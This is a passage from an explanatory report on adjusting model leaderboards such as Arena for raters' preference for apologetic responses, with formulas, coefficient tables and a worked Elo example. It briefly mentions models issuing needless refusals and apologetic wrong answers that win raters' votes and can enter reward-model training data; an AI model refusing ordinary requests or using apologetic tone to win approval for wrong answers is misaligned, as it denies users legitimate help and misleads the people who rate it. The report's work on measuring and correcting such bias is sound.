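As before, r is a score, here for each model rather than each response. The value of a is 1 if a response contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't, and γ (gamma) is the effect of an apology. If both responses apologise, or neither does, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If only A apologises, γ is added to A's side.

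The programme fits this formula to all its comparisons and then ranks the models by r alone. The ranking estimates how the models would compare if none of them apologised.

### Style and sentiment control on Arena

The best-known use of this method is on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that LMSYS launched in 2023 and that is now called Arena. *Does style matter?* (2024), an LMSYS post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced the site's "style control", which adds terms for the length of a response and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

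Each term uses the difference between the two responses' values divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The measures are then put on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting.

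The ranking changed a good deal. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed first.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the factors that the ranking adjusts for. A language model sorted each response into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

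| Feature | Coefficient with formatting and length | Coefficient without them |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Length | 0.238 | not included |

Most tone coefficients were closer to zero once the formula included length and formatting, so some of the apparent preference for cheerful responses probably came from how they looked. Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but that figure also reflects which models wrote the responses.

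None of this estimates the effect of apologies. The tone labels distinguish enthusiasm from coldness, and an apology could plausibly be labelled positive, neutral or negative. The 2024 post suggests counting words associated with refusals, which would probably have picked up "sorry", but its style control didn't include that count.

Style control is still in use in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* gives it as an example of how the site extends the Bradley-Terry model, and its leaderboard dataset includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking went back to having no style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, the site added two further corrections for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for a bias towards the response on the left,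 and the other for an advantage that models have when the earlier replies in the conversation came from the same company's models.

LMArena planned to add sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard, but seems not to have done so. Its changelog has no entry for sentiment control up to late October 2026, and the style control data supplied with the 140,000 conversations it released in July 2025 covered only length and formatting.

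A rating programme can use the same method for apologies. LMArena has published its ranking software, Arena-Rank, which lets users add their own features. The programme would have to label which responses contain an apology, but apologies are among the easier things to label reliably.

### A worked example

Suppose model A apologises in 30% of its responses and model B in 5%, independently of each other, and an apology has a coefficient of 0.24. Comparisons between the two models then divide as follows.

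| Who apologises | Share of comparisons | Change in A's log-odds |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Only A | 28.5% | +0.24 |
| Only B | 3.5% | −0.24 |
| Both | 1.5% | 0 |
| Neither | 66.5% | 0 |

On average, apologies add (0.285 − 0.035) × 0.24 = 0.06 to A's log-odds. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts this to Elo points:

$$0.06 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \approx 10$$

If A leads B by 35 points on the leaderboard, about 10 of those points come from A apologising more often, so the adjusted lead is about 25 points. The adjustment lowers A's expected share of wins from 55% to just under 54%. A change of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models but would hardly matter between a strong model and a weak one.

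The coefficient of 0.24 is uncertain. The invented audit that produced it had an interval of about 20 to 64 points for the Elo difference between a model that always apologises and one that never does. The apology rates here differ by a quarter as much, so the adjustment could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 16 points.

### Why ordinary ratings give a misleading coefficient

The simplest way to get γ is to estimate it from the programme's existing ratings, as Arena does for style. For apologies, this estimate can be badly wrong. It doesn't matter if good models apologise more, because the scores r account for one model being better than another overall, but they can't account for differences in quality between one model's responses. A model is more likely to apologise in a response that refuses a request or follows a mistake.

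Suppose raters choose an ordinary answer with an apology 56% of the time over an equally good one without it, which gives the true coefficient of 0.24. But half of the apologies in the existing ratings come with needless refusals, which win only 32% of the time. Together, the apologetic responses win 44% of their comparisons, and the estimated coefficient is:

$$\ln\frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx -0.24$$

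The adjustment now has the wrong sign, so it would add 10 points to model A's score instead of subtracting 10, as if raters had unfairly marked it down for its tone. In effect, this would compensate model A for its needless refusals. The error can also go the other way, because an apology after a user's objection may come with a corrected answer, and raters may like the correction.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The coefficient for loading time implies that users prefer responses that load more slowly, which is hard to take at face value. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with deeper thought, but adds that something it didn't measure could explain the result.

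Controlling for loading time alone still moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If slow responses had won because they were better, this adjustment would have taken away credit the model deserved.

A programme could add terms for refusals and earlier mistakes, but it would have to identify everything else that tends to accompany an apology. Randomised minimal pairs avoid this problem because only the apology varies. The programme can estimate γ from these pairs, then hold it fixed and use its ordinary ratings to estimate only the models' scores.

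A coefficient estimated from nearly identical responses may still be too large for ordinary comparisons, where other differences matter more, as they did for the automated judges. The estimate should therefore come from the part of the audit that varies both whether a response apologises and whether its answer is correct. The programme also needs separate coefficients for refusals and replies to corrections if the audit finds that apologies affect their ratings differently. If the programme has decided that an apology deserves credit, such as after a real mistake, it should set *a* to zero so that the adjustment doesn't remove that credit.

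### Choosing between the remedies

| | Tone blinding | Adjustment | Rater training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Preparing and checking responses for as long as rating continues; about twice as many ratings with two groups | An audit of perhaps 1,500 choices, then little more than labelling apologies | About an hour per rater, plus practice material and regular tests |
| What it can remove | Most of the effect on each rating, including halo effects on accuracy | The average effect on models' scores | Part of the effect, mainly in cases like the practice examples |
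| What it leaves | Clues to tone in the content, and apologies that the reward model can still read | Individual choices that the apology changed | Any influence that raters don't notice or can't resist |
| What it may damage | Admissions of error, hedges, clarity and condolences | The ranking, if the coefficient is wrong | Good apologies, if raters learn to distrust them |
| Where it fits best | Accuracy scores | Rankings of finished models | Tone, helpfulness and overall preference |

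Adjustment is the cheapest way to correct a leaderboard, but it can't correct individual ratings. In the earlier audit example, correct answers won about 40 fewer of every 1,000 comparisons when the wrong answer included an apology. An adjustment can correct the models' average scores for those lost wins, but it can't identify which 40 comparisons went wrong. If the programme uses the same choices to train a reward model, the training data still includes about 40 examples of people preferring a wrong answer.

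Blinding can prevent those choices if raters recognise the correct answer once the apology is removed, so it is worth the expense when an audit finds that apologies raise the accuracy scores of wrong answers. The programme needs to blind only the raters who score accuracy. Raters who score tone have to see the apology, and of the three remedies, only training can help them decide whether it was deserved.

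A programme can combine these remedies, but it must remeasure the apology effect after each change. If training reduces raters' preference for the apologetic version from 56% to 53%, γ falls from 0.24 to 0.12, and apologies account for only about 5 points of model A's lead. An adjustment that still used 0.24 would subtract twice as much as it should. If raters never saw the apologies, the correct adjustment would be zero.
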